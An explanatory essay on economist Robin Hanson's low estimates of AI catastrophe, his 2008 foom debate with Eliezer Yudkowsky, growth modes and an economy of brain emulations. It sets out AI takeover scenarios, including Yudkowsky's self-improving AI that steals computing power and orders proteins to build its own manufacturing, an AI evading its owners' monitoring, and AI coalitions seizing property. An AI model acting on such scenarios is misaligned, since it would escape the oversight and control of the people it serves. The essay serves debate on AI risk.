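# Robin Hanson's case for a low probability of AI-caused catastrophe

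## Who Robin Hanson is and what probabilities he has stated

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has argued since 2008 that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to wipe out humanity or violently overthrow it. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* also lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, in which people bet on uncertain events and the prices serve as forecasts. Much of his writing on AI appears on his blog, Overcoming Bias. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would.

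Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once shared that blog with Hanson and debated him there in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks that if anyone builds a superhumanly capable AI under present conditions, it will most likely kill everyone on Earth.

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. P(doom) is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, though people often differ on which outcomes and how many years it covers. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend.

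Foom is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) describes a small team, with resources that are tiny on a world scale, that finds a big improvement to its AI's design. The better system helps the team find several more. Within hours to months the AI is more effective than everyone else combined at one decisive task, perhaps stealing resources or improving itself further. A believer in foom therefore has to believe that one project will outpace all the others, which is a stronger claim than that machines will one day be very clever or that a world full of them will grow quickly.

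### The figures

Two of the probabilities attributed to Hanson are second-hand. According to a comment on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, Hanson gave about a 1% chance to an AI that rapidly improves itself ("fooms") and destroys the world, and thought this was enough to justify some precautions. According to a reply, the 1% covers only an AI from a very small group, which starts at a millionth of the world economy or less and very quickly outgrows the rest. It excludes AI from large corporations and governments, an arms race that ends in war, and evolution among AIs that destroys whatever people value. The reply reports a range of 1% to 50% for AI risk as a whole.

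The reply also includes a figure of 80% in connection with brain emulations (ems), but the wording is ambiguous. It could mean that ems make up most of the risk, or that they make up most of what Hanson then expected AI to be. Other readers on the forum have guessed that he puts the probability of foom at about 5%, which suggests that even people who followed him closely could not determine his estimate.

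Hanson's own posts are firm in tone but give few numbers. In 2017 he recalled only that he had given foom "a much lower probability" than Yudkowsky did. His clearest figure comes from *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, where he put the foom scenario at "much less than one percent". He rates it so low because it requires several unlikely things to happen together. An AI must find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and works across a wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. It must also turn from a tool into an agent with its own goals, those goals must change radically as it grows, and owners who test and monitor it heavily must fail to notice. The essay supports the low second-hand figure for foom, but the range of 1% to 50% still rests on second-hand reports.

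The figure now most often linked with Hanson, a P(doom) below 1%, dates from July 2024, when he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, for about two hours. The figure is in Shapira's words, from his summary of their disagreement in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, which puts Shapira's own P(doom) at around 50%. The episode's full title, in Shapira (2024), *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, is a question about whether near-term extinction from AGI is plausible (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the mental work a person can). The figure may therefore refer to extinction fairly soon, which is much narrower than any AI catastrophe at any date.

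In an interview from about 2026, Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, he gives "at least a 1% chance" to the future in *The Age of Em*, in which ems are the first AI to reach human level. He was explaining why that future is likely enough to deserve a book, not estimating the risk of catastrophe, and he regards it as a fairly good future.

| Date | Figure | Event covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | About 1% | A very small group's AI fooms and takes over or destroys the world | LessWrong comments, second-hand |
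| Undated | 1% to 50% | All existential risk from AI, ems included | LessWrong comment, second-hand |
| 2017, recalling the 2008 debate | "Much lower" than Yudkowsky's, no number | Foom | *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, his own words |
| April 2023 | Much less than 1% | Foom by an AI agent whose goals change radically | Quillette, his own words |
| July 2024 | Below 1% | "P(doom)", in a debate about near-term extinction | Shapira, second-hand |
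| About 2026 | At least 1% | Ems are the first human-level AI (not a catastrophe) | Info-Tech, his own words |

These numbers are not successive estimates of a single probability. The drop from about 1% to much less than 1% could mean that Hanson changed his mind or that the later figure depends on more conditions. A range that reaches 50% is consistent with 1% for foom because the range also covers wars, corporate and government systems, and slow evolutionary change.

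The Quillette essay also describes two other ways AI could leave most people dead, without giving a probability for either. In one, machines take most jobs suddenly, and people who own no AI or related assets starve unless charity or insurance supports them. Hanson doubts that this is the most likely course but calls it "likely enough to be worth considering". In the other, a coalition of AIs and their human allies seizes everyone else's property in what he calls a "grabby" revolution, and most humans are killed or starve. He writes that such revolutions have happened before and remain possible with or without AI. The only percentage Hanson himself gives for a disaster is for foom alone, and the claim that he puts *all* AI doom below 1% is based on Shapira's summary.

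Other forecasters have also given low probabilities. Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, quoted a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in prediction, gave 0.38%. By 2026 some prominent researchers were stating far higher risks. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported in "AISN #81" that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% for human extinction within a decade. Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in "'Sock puppets'" that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high.

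### What he declines to count

Hanson's low numbers apply only to the first half of the definition of an AI catastrophe. He expects the second half, in which humans lose control of the future. In the Info-Tech interview he says that more capable AIs would come to run the world, with everyone else at their mercy, and calls this "a pretty robust prediction". Farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, and he sees no reason for the pattern to stop. If P(doom) counted every permanent loss of human control, at any date and by any route, his would have to be high.

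He leaves this outcome out because he regards it as the ordinary fate of a generation. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, he argued that values change faster when human capacities grow faster, so as growth speeds up, people live to see more powerful successors whose values they dislike. In the 2017 post, he concludes that parents can save for a comfortable retirement but cannot go on ruling the world, and that wills and contracts have never changed this. Some people want today's humans to keep strong control over all later generations, biological or robotic, a problem Hanson calls "both very hard, and not obviously worth solving". On his account, society has reason to work on AI risk now only if foom is likely or if society wants that control.

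In the Quillette essay, Hanson writes that AIs' share of the world's wealth could grow without any violence if they saved more patiently than humans, produced more, or were harder to rob. People could live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilization. He notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position under the rules that now decide which humans run things.

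Hanson grants in the Info-Tech interview that it would be "pretty bad" if AI killed off humanity. But he says he worries most about a future in which a competent world government sets rules that stop civilization from expanding and can enforce them indefinitely.

### Fear of change and fear of the other

If losing control to one's descendants is normal, the alarm over AI needs some other explanation, and Hanson offered two in the spring of 2023. The first is that people fear the future itself. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson (2023) assumes that human culture is very plastic, that it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, people alive today may share the world with human descendants who are stronger than they are and hold quite different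 values, and who would therefore be "unaligned" even without AI.

He then compares this default future with foom and finds three differences. Under foom, our descendants are made of "metal and math", change is much faster, and a single victorious AI is less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of people it has overtaken. He thinks the first difference hardly matters and the second is implausible. He takes the third more seriously, and he admits that a peaceful retirement for the old is "far from assured" even without foom, if culture comes to change as much in a decade as it now does in a thousand years. His position is less reassuring than his percentages suggest, because part of his argument against a special fear of AI is that people should also fear their human successors more.

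Hanson cites nuclear energy, which the public in effect voted down fifty years ago, and genetic engineering as evidence that vivid pictures of the future frighten people. One reader, commenting on the post, objected that many people who fear superhuman AI, including Yudkowsky, generally welcome new technology, and that they fear this one because more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct. The objection has force, because a general dread of change may explain the opinion polls but doesn't explain well why technology enthusiasts single out AI.

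Hanson's second explanation, which fits them better, is that people "other" AIs, treating them as a group to distrust and dominate, as people have long treated foreigners and rivals. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after he recorded conversations on AI risk with more than a dozen people, he calls this his best single predictor of who worries. People who feel more partial to humans also tend to see AIs as alike, selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring. They tend to expect human values to stay within bounds set by some human core, and to credit today's peace more to goodwill than to law and competition. Hanson argues that because these are separate questions, the correlation between people's answers suggests that partiality drives them.

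That inference is weaker than he suggests. Someone who first concluded on technical grounds that training produces alien goals would give several of the same answers, and Hanson concedes that causation runs in both directions. Even if the people who hold a fear are biased, the fear may still be correct.

Joe Carlsmith's January 2024 essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* responds in detail to Hanson's accusation. Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues that people like Yudkowsky don't object to AIs for being made of silicon and are generally willing to care about their welfare. He also argues that some differences warrant fear. For example, it isn't bigotry to keep power from a neighbour who likes to murder. Hanson's accusation therefore works only if AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or build a worthless future.

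Hanson supports this partly by claiming that AIs will resemble us, because companies will build them to fill human roles and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. Carlsmith calls this "under-argued". He objects that training a system to fit into the human economy does not show that it has human-like values, and that laws protecting humans may no longer restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. This objection bears directly on the probability because it concerns whether people survive. One commenter on the essay defended Hanson with a point Carlsmith had passed over, that AIs need not unite against humans any more than clever people unite against everyone else.

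Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the other half of the case, that human values will drift a long way even without AI. He finds in it "something important and uncomfortable" but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Hanson. If future humans would by default build a world that we would consider worthless, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it *more*. Hanson likes to reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that nearly any creature is glad to have the values it has, even a race bent on maximizing suffering. The better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would approve of us. Perhaps Aristotle could be argued out of defending slavery. But Hanson holds that reason has had little to do with how values change, so he cannot easily rely on that hope.

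Hanson has kept to his position since. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responded to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the day it came out. In his paraphrase, they argue that we can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so a powerful AI will want strange things and kill us to get them. He objects that the same reasoning would condemn *any* descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares see culture as minor relative to DNA. This matters because his parallel between AIs and human descendants fails if shared biology keeps human values within limits, since AIs lack that biology. *Don't Other AIs*, another post by Hanson, followed in September 2026.

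Hanson comes closest to answering Carlsmith in the Info-Tech interview, where he says he does not place much importance on the future sharing his values. He wants the future to be large and full of beings who find their lives about as meaningful as most humans ever have. A world run by AIs could meet that standard if AIs can be happy. Hanson thinks such states of mind are probably common, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they are rare and would not arise unless someone carefully built them in.

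## The 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over a sudden takeover

Hanson's low probability for foom comes out of a long argument with Yudkowsky. They first argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in June 2008. Between mid-November and mid-December that year they exchanged dozens of posts, and Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the posts and a transcript as a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

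Both men expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, and thought growth could then become very fast. A blogger on the economics site Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson but was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether growth would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole world economy speeding up together. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of foom objected to its speed, but that Hanson objected to its being local.

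The Jane Street audience voted on whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would soon dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Before the debate, 45 people said yes and 40 said no. Afterwards, 32 said yes and 33 said no, and many more were undecided. Hanson noted that contrarians usually win such debates and took little credit for the shift.

### How one AI could outgrow the world

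Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as the same kind of process, a search for rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection designed the brain, and brains then produced science and technology. But science has hardly changed the brain's design, so brains have stayed much the same while their inventions accumulated. An AI that understood its own code could redesign its own mind.

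Yudkowsky illustrated this with compound interest. If a fixed investment pays out at a rate *m* and the owner spends the proceeds, the total paid out by time *t* is *y = mt*, a straight line. If the owner reinvests everything, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, so *dy/dt = my*, which gives the exponential *y = e^(mt)*. Yudkowsky thought that human brains, working at a constant rate on a growing stock of knowledge, had already produced roughly exponential progress. He expected a steeper curve once that progress also improved the brain doing the work.

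Whether a self-improving AI would advance suddenly depends on how much further improvement each improvement yields. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. In a uranium pile where each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average, the reaction dies out, while at 1.0006 it grows on its own. Similarly, an AI below the critical level would make some improvements to itself and then stall. Above that level, each improvement would lead to more than enough further improvement to keep the process going. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that diminishing returns would balance this feedback so exactly that progress stayed smooth.

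At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can do useful work on its own design. At some point, probably before it could write its own textbook on AI theory, the AI's improvements become self-sustaining. It absorbs what it needs from the internet and rents or steals more computing power. Then it designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that returns the finished molecules within 72 hours, and uses them to start building its own manufacturing base.

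Yudkowsky expected the jump in ability to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", partly because computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second and neurons at about two hundred. He later said that his argument would work just as well if the jump took two years.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson first estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that this could happen in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant some years of work to reach the critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology.

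Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Hanson measured the total capacity to get things done, which is roughly economic output, while Yudkowsky measured the quality of thought. Yudkowsky guessed that scientists could think a thousand times faster if they stopped following false leads and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson's measure is better for judging a contest against everybody else, but it doesn't show how quickly better thinking turns into output.

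Hanson was also unpersuaded by the mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of those things and ignores whatever slows them down can draw a growth curve that goes to infinity. A real foom needs a feedback loop much stronger than everything that damps it.

The disagreement rested on different views of what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, or basic design, and guessed that about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality would be enough to build a powerful mind. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the enormous stock of particular facts, routines and strategies that a mind has picked up. He compared a mind to New York, which has badly placed roads and old pipes. Nobody could lure its residents away with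 a better-planned city in the desert, because New York's value comes from a great many people doing a great many specific things. In Hanson's view, a newly built AI in a basement would have almost no content, and to take over it would have to acquire content faster than the rest of the world combined.

Hanson also argued that the rest of the world would learn from the leading project. He pointed to a large literature on innovation which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that these spread to competitors. One team may have thirty tricks that its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty of their own, and each side picks up the other's. The advantages of running on silicon would not put one project ahead, because every competing team has them. In a November 2008 post, he listed factors that widen the gap between competitors (unequal resources, early wins that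 make later wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices) and factors that narrow it, such as shared standards and dependence on one another's products.

Yudkowsky's best evidence against Hanson's view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have nearly the same parts, and only about five million years of evolution separate them, yet chimpanzees play almost no role in the economy. A modest change in design seems to have made an overwhelming difference. Hanson replied that the change let humans accumulate culture through language, and that culture is content rather than design. He added, less convincingly, that chimpanzees are useless to employers mainly because nobody has domesticated them. When the two discussed this at Jane Street, Hanson granted that something important had happened to humans and asked how many more such things were left to find.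 Yudkowsky thought one or two would be enough. The comparison shows that a design change can be decisive, but not that a small team could find another one as large.

### Douglas Engelbart's tools

Hanson had opened the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to spend millions on a set of tools that help improve one another. It would keep the results to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success, and then offered the closest real case he knew.

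In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed that people use computers to augment their own intellect. He saw before almost anyone that computer tools could help build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account, conditions were close to ideal for a takeoff. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that giving the team a glimpse of modern software would have changed much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that only a large community of builders and users discovers.

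Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team had never really entered a cycle in which better tools helped it build still better ones. The tools made it easier to cut and paste, but they didn't help with the hard part of writing, which happens in the brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. The team also got most of its technology from the outside world. If a group produces 1% of the progress it depends on and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. An AI that did *all* of the research itself would not have this problem.

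Yudkowsky's answer is a good one, and it means that Engelbart's failure is evidence only about small teams whose tools leave the thinking to people. But he also concedes a good deal to Hanson, since by his own arithmetic no project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world until its AI can do most of the work that outsiders now do. One reader of the exchange observed that Engelbart's vision did eventually come true, as the internet and the rest of modern computing, which belong to everyone.

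### Lumpiness

Hanson later put the dispute in terms of lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. A team that finds a very large lump may get far ahead before anyone can copy it. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he called this the main reason he could see for expecting local growth, and he proposed using citations to check how lumpy AI progress is. In most research fields, citations are distributed across papers in almost the same way once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they were not.

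The test is weaker than it looks. Hanson added that citations might track a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of the advance, in which case every field would look alike, no matter how lumpy its progress was. A commenter objected that small steps can still produce a sudden jump if nothing works until the last one is in place. With the atomic bomb, many small improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield, and then together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

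In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguished lumpiness in innovation from lumpiness in tasks. He was discussing a report by Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, who pictured advanced AI as a large collection of narrow services, such as translation, planning or software testing, often supplied by separate firms. A service with such a narrow job has little reason to take over the world. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a single system trained end to end tends to beat one assembled from parts, so a general agent would eventually outperform the collection.

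Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario resembled Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow so large. A firm makes something itself when the work needs close coordination and buys it when a contract is enough, so it has reasons to stay small as well as to grow. Hanson saw no reason to assume that software would be different.

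Shah has so far been closer to the truth about tasks. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that do a very wide range of jobs, and specialists mostly build on top of them. But lumpy tasks don't imply lumpy innovation, because several companies can each own a model that does nearly everything without any of them being far ahead.

### AlphaGo Zero and the rise of deep learning

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. It became superhuman in three days and stronger than every earlier version, with a simpler design. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), took this as evidence for his side. Hanson expected the need for content such as centuries of accumulated Go knowledge to hold an AI back, but DeepMind had discarded that knowledge and got a better player. Yudkowsky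 also argued that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead without a market of suppliers behind it, and that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being out of human reach in about two years, without any self-improvement.

Hanson answered that computer science has always produced simple general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that outperform humans at particular tasks. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed, because most real problems take complex combinations of tools. In his 2018 post on lumpiness, he compared the program to a single big earthquake, which should not much change anyone's estimate of how big earthquakes usually are. Two large advances in a row would impress him more. Yudkowsky complained that it was hard to see what could change Hanson's mind "short of the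 world actually ending".

Go is a poor stand-in for the economy because its rules are fixed and a program can easily play itself millions of times, so Hanson was right to be unmoved on that point. In his reply, he also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, found that he still expected it to be at least a century away, a timeline that now looks far too slow.

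Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, then surprised both men. Yudkowsky has admitted that in the 2010s it scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had suggested. But he argues that this mistake supports his side of the debate, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler design and broader abilities than he had expected, which put the truth even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

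The most careful attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post. It goes through the ebook of the debate for predictions that later events could bear on, and asks whether each outcome would have been more surprising to a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
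| Which comes first, AI or brain emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a little | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does an AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less than people think | Yes | Unclear |
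| Does progress come from a few insights or many? | A few | Many | Depends on the reading |

The author concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, and gave particular weight to computing power. Almost every advance since 2012 has needed far more hardware than the last, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. On the disputed question of human knowledge, the author noted that DeepMind's StarCraft program had to start from human games, and that language models learn from much of what people have written.

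Several commenters disagreed. One would have given the point about sharing to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain new systems from scratch and reuse very little of the old ones. Another argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc shows he really expected a great deal of custom engineering for each skill. This seems to me the most serious criticism of him. He was right that content matters, but he thought people would have to put it in piece by piece, and a fairly simple learning method turned out to absorb it in bulk. The post also put Hanson's probability of doom below 1%, and a commenter objected that Hanson had given about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. The commenter had no more recent link, but recalled seeing Hanson discuss the figure on Twitter a few times.

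### The evidence of 2026

The post stops in 2023, and since then there has been more concrete evidence about who can keep a lead. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", October 2026). Anthropic reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that one of its internal models had found the core of a refutation ten days before that release. Hanson would predict that rivals reach the same breakthrough at nearly the same time, as these two did.

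Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a direct way for a leading developer's rivals to reduce its lead. Reuters (November 2026), in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...", reported that an unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge because each would store it in its own private form. Distillation avoids this problem because the weaker model needs only the stronger one's answers.

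But it works only on models that outsiders can use. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to pay for it, and Hanson asked why firms then keep so few. A laboratory that uses its best model mainly for its own research has a strong reason to keep more secrets. The leading projects also have enormous amounts of hardware, unlike a team in a basement, and Hanson's 2008 list of things that let a winner pull away includes unequal resources and cumulative advantage. His argument is much stronger against a tiny project than against one of a handful of giant ones.

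The most direct evidence on Yudkowsky's feedback loop comes from METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data. "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (METR, November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

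This fits Hanson's view less well than the leaks do, because the gain comes from AI working on AI inside one company, which is trying to keep it there. It is still far short of foom. The doubled pace shows that the loop exists, but Yudkowsky's argument requires each gain to be more than enough to produce the next, and we can't tell whether that is happening from one comparison between two periods.

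By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This seems much like Engelbart's team, which had excellent tools but still relied on people for the work that limits the speed of progress. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). The two laboratories measure progress differently, so the gap between their reports may be smaller than it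 looks. If the gap is real and rivals cannot match Anthropic's speed by copying it, Anthropic's lead should grow, which is the local growth that Hanson has long thought unlikely.

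## Fast growth shared by the whole economy, and the place of humans in it

Hanson expects the world economy as a whole to grow much faster, though he doubts that one AI project will outgrow the rest of the world. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, growing about 4.7% a year, and he thinks it could one day double every few months. An economy that doubles every two months becomes 64 times larger in a year. One that doubles every month, as in several of his forecasts, becomes about 4,000 times larger.

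### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) looked for a pattern in world output over the past two million years. Direct figures go back only a century or two. For earlier periods he used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population, since consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced the population figures for the earliest periods with newer estimates, giving him 54 data points. He found that the data fit well with a few growth modes, which are long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

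He used a standard formula from economics to join an old mode to a new one. If the old mode alone would produce *x* and the new one *y*, total output is *(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)*. When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up, as they would for two economies that don't interact. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which drew workers from farming but also supplied it with better technology.

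| Mode | Doubling time | Came to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 145 times |

The table includes animal brains as a rough guide to the pace of change before there was an economy. To estimate the next mode's growth rate, Hanson assumed that the speed-up over industry would be about as large as the speed-ups between earlier modes. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by each of the three speed-ups gives a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". At 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

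The date is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson's forecasts have also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *AI risk again*, from March 2023, he expected it in "the next few centuries", with a doubling every few months or faster, perhaps followed by another jump within a year or two.

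His estimates of how long the change would take have varied less. The 1998 paper illustrates a transition in which growth picks up slightly in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Hanson puts the change at five years in *Testing My Growth Model* and at roughly a decade in the 2023 post. He expects growth to speed up in large parts of the world together, as it did in the farming and industrial revolutions, because innovations spread.

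There are good reasons to doubt the details. When Hanson fitted his models using only data up to 1900, a simple sum of growth modes predicted that output would rise 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model, the one in the table, predicted only a 22-fold rise. It also implies that industrial growth has not yet reached its full rate. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says that the world is slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, which would mean growth of over 11% a year. Growth this century has been nearer 3% or 4%.

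Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on the blog Cold Takes, points out that the record might show continuous acceleration rather than separate growth modes. Hanson tested a simple curve of that kind, which fitted much worse and reached infinity in 2004. But a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* notes that his paper, like nearly all the literature, never properly addresses how to measure fit. Three speed-ups, one of them in the growth of animal brain size, are enough to make another jump believable. They don't show whether the economy would then double in weeks or in years, and in another version of his abstract Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode.

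### Whether history limits what AI can do

Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, objected to the whole method of judging AI risk from past economic transitions. Shapira thinks AI calls for the same reasoning about causes that we would use to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity. We would work out what the explosion would do, rather than note that economic transitions usually take a decade.

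Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had offered no other way to estimate how fast things would change, and had only appealed to uncertainty. Shapira answered that a machine that can plan its way to almost any goal probably has a simple design, so the path to the first one need not be long. This gives a reason why change could be fast, but doesn't estimate how fast. In their 2024 debate, Shapira added that past growth was exponential while human brains stayed the same, and that growth might follow a quite different curve once brains improve too. Hanson answered that every past transition also removed some limit on growth, so his model already allows for such a jump. He conceded that an observer in the distant past might have foreseen faster growth but not the separate steps in which it came.

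Shapira's tiger analogy is harder to answer. When the human economy sped up in the 1700s, tigers would have had a few decades to react, but they adapt by natural selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson's trends show the human world growing together, but many other species lost their habitat to that growth. Hanson replied that animals could not monitor a threat or coordinate against it, while people have institutions that do both.

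People are better placed than tigers, but the analogy is a problem for Hanson's own forecast as well as for foom. If the economy doubles every two months, it doubles 24 times in a four-year term of government and grows almost 17-million-fold. Hanson may be right that a decade of transition is enough time to test new software, but it is less clear that legislatures and courts could keep up with the growth that followed.

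### An economy of emulations

Hanson describes a fast economy in most detail in *The Age of Em*. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the time it takes to raise people limits growth today, and that factories could make computers for new ems much faster. He guesses that this economy would double about once a month. A typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so a month would feel to it like about 80 years.

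In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that ems matter little while they are expensive but replace human workers wholesale once they are cheap enough. The early brain scans used to make ems would probably destroy the brain. Employers would at first want to scan adults at the peak of their careers, and later younger people, perhaps even children, who can learn new kinds of work. Because one good lawyer or engineer could be copied millions of times, most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people.

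Cheap copying also drives down wages. If an em earned much more than its hardware and energy cost, someone would profit by making another copy, and copying would continue until wages fell close to that cost. Humans competing for the same jobs would earn no more than ems, which may be too little to live on. Econlib quotes Hanson as saying most of our recognisable descendants will live near subsistence, while the few who are not robots might stay well off.

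Those few humans would live on what they own. Humans start out with all the land, shares and other capital, and if the economy doubles every month, their investments might too. Hanson expects many of them to become very rich very quickly. But he says ems would make all the detailed decisions, because they would understand what was going on and retired humans would not.

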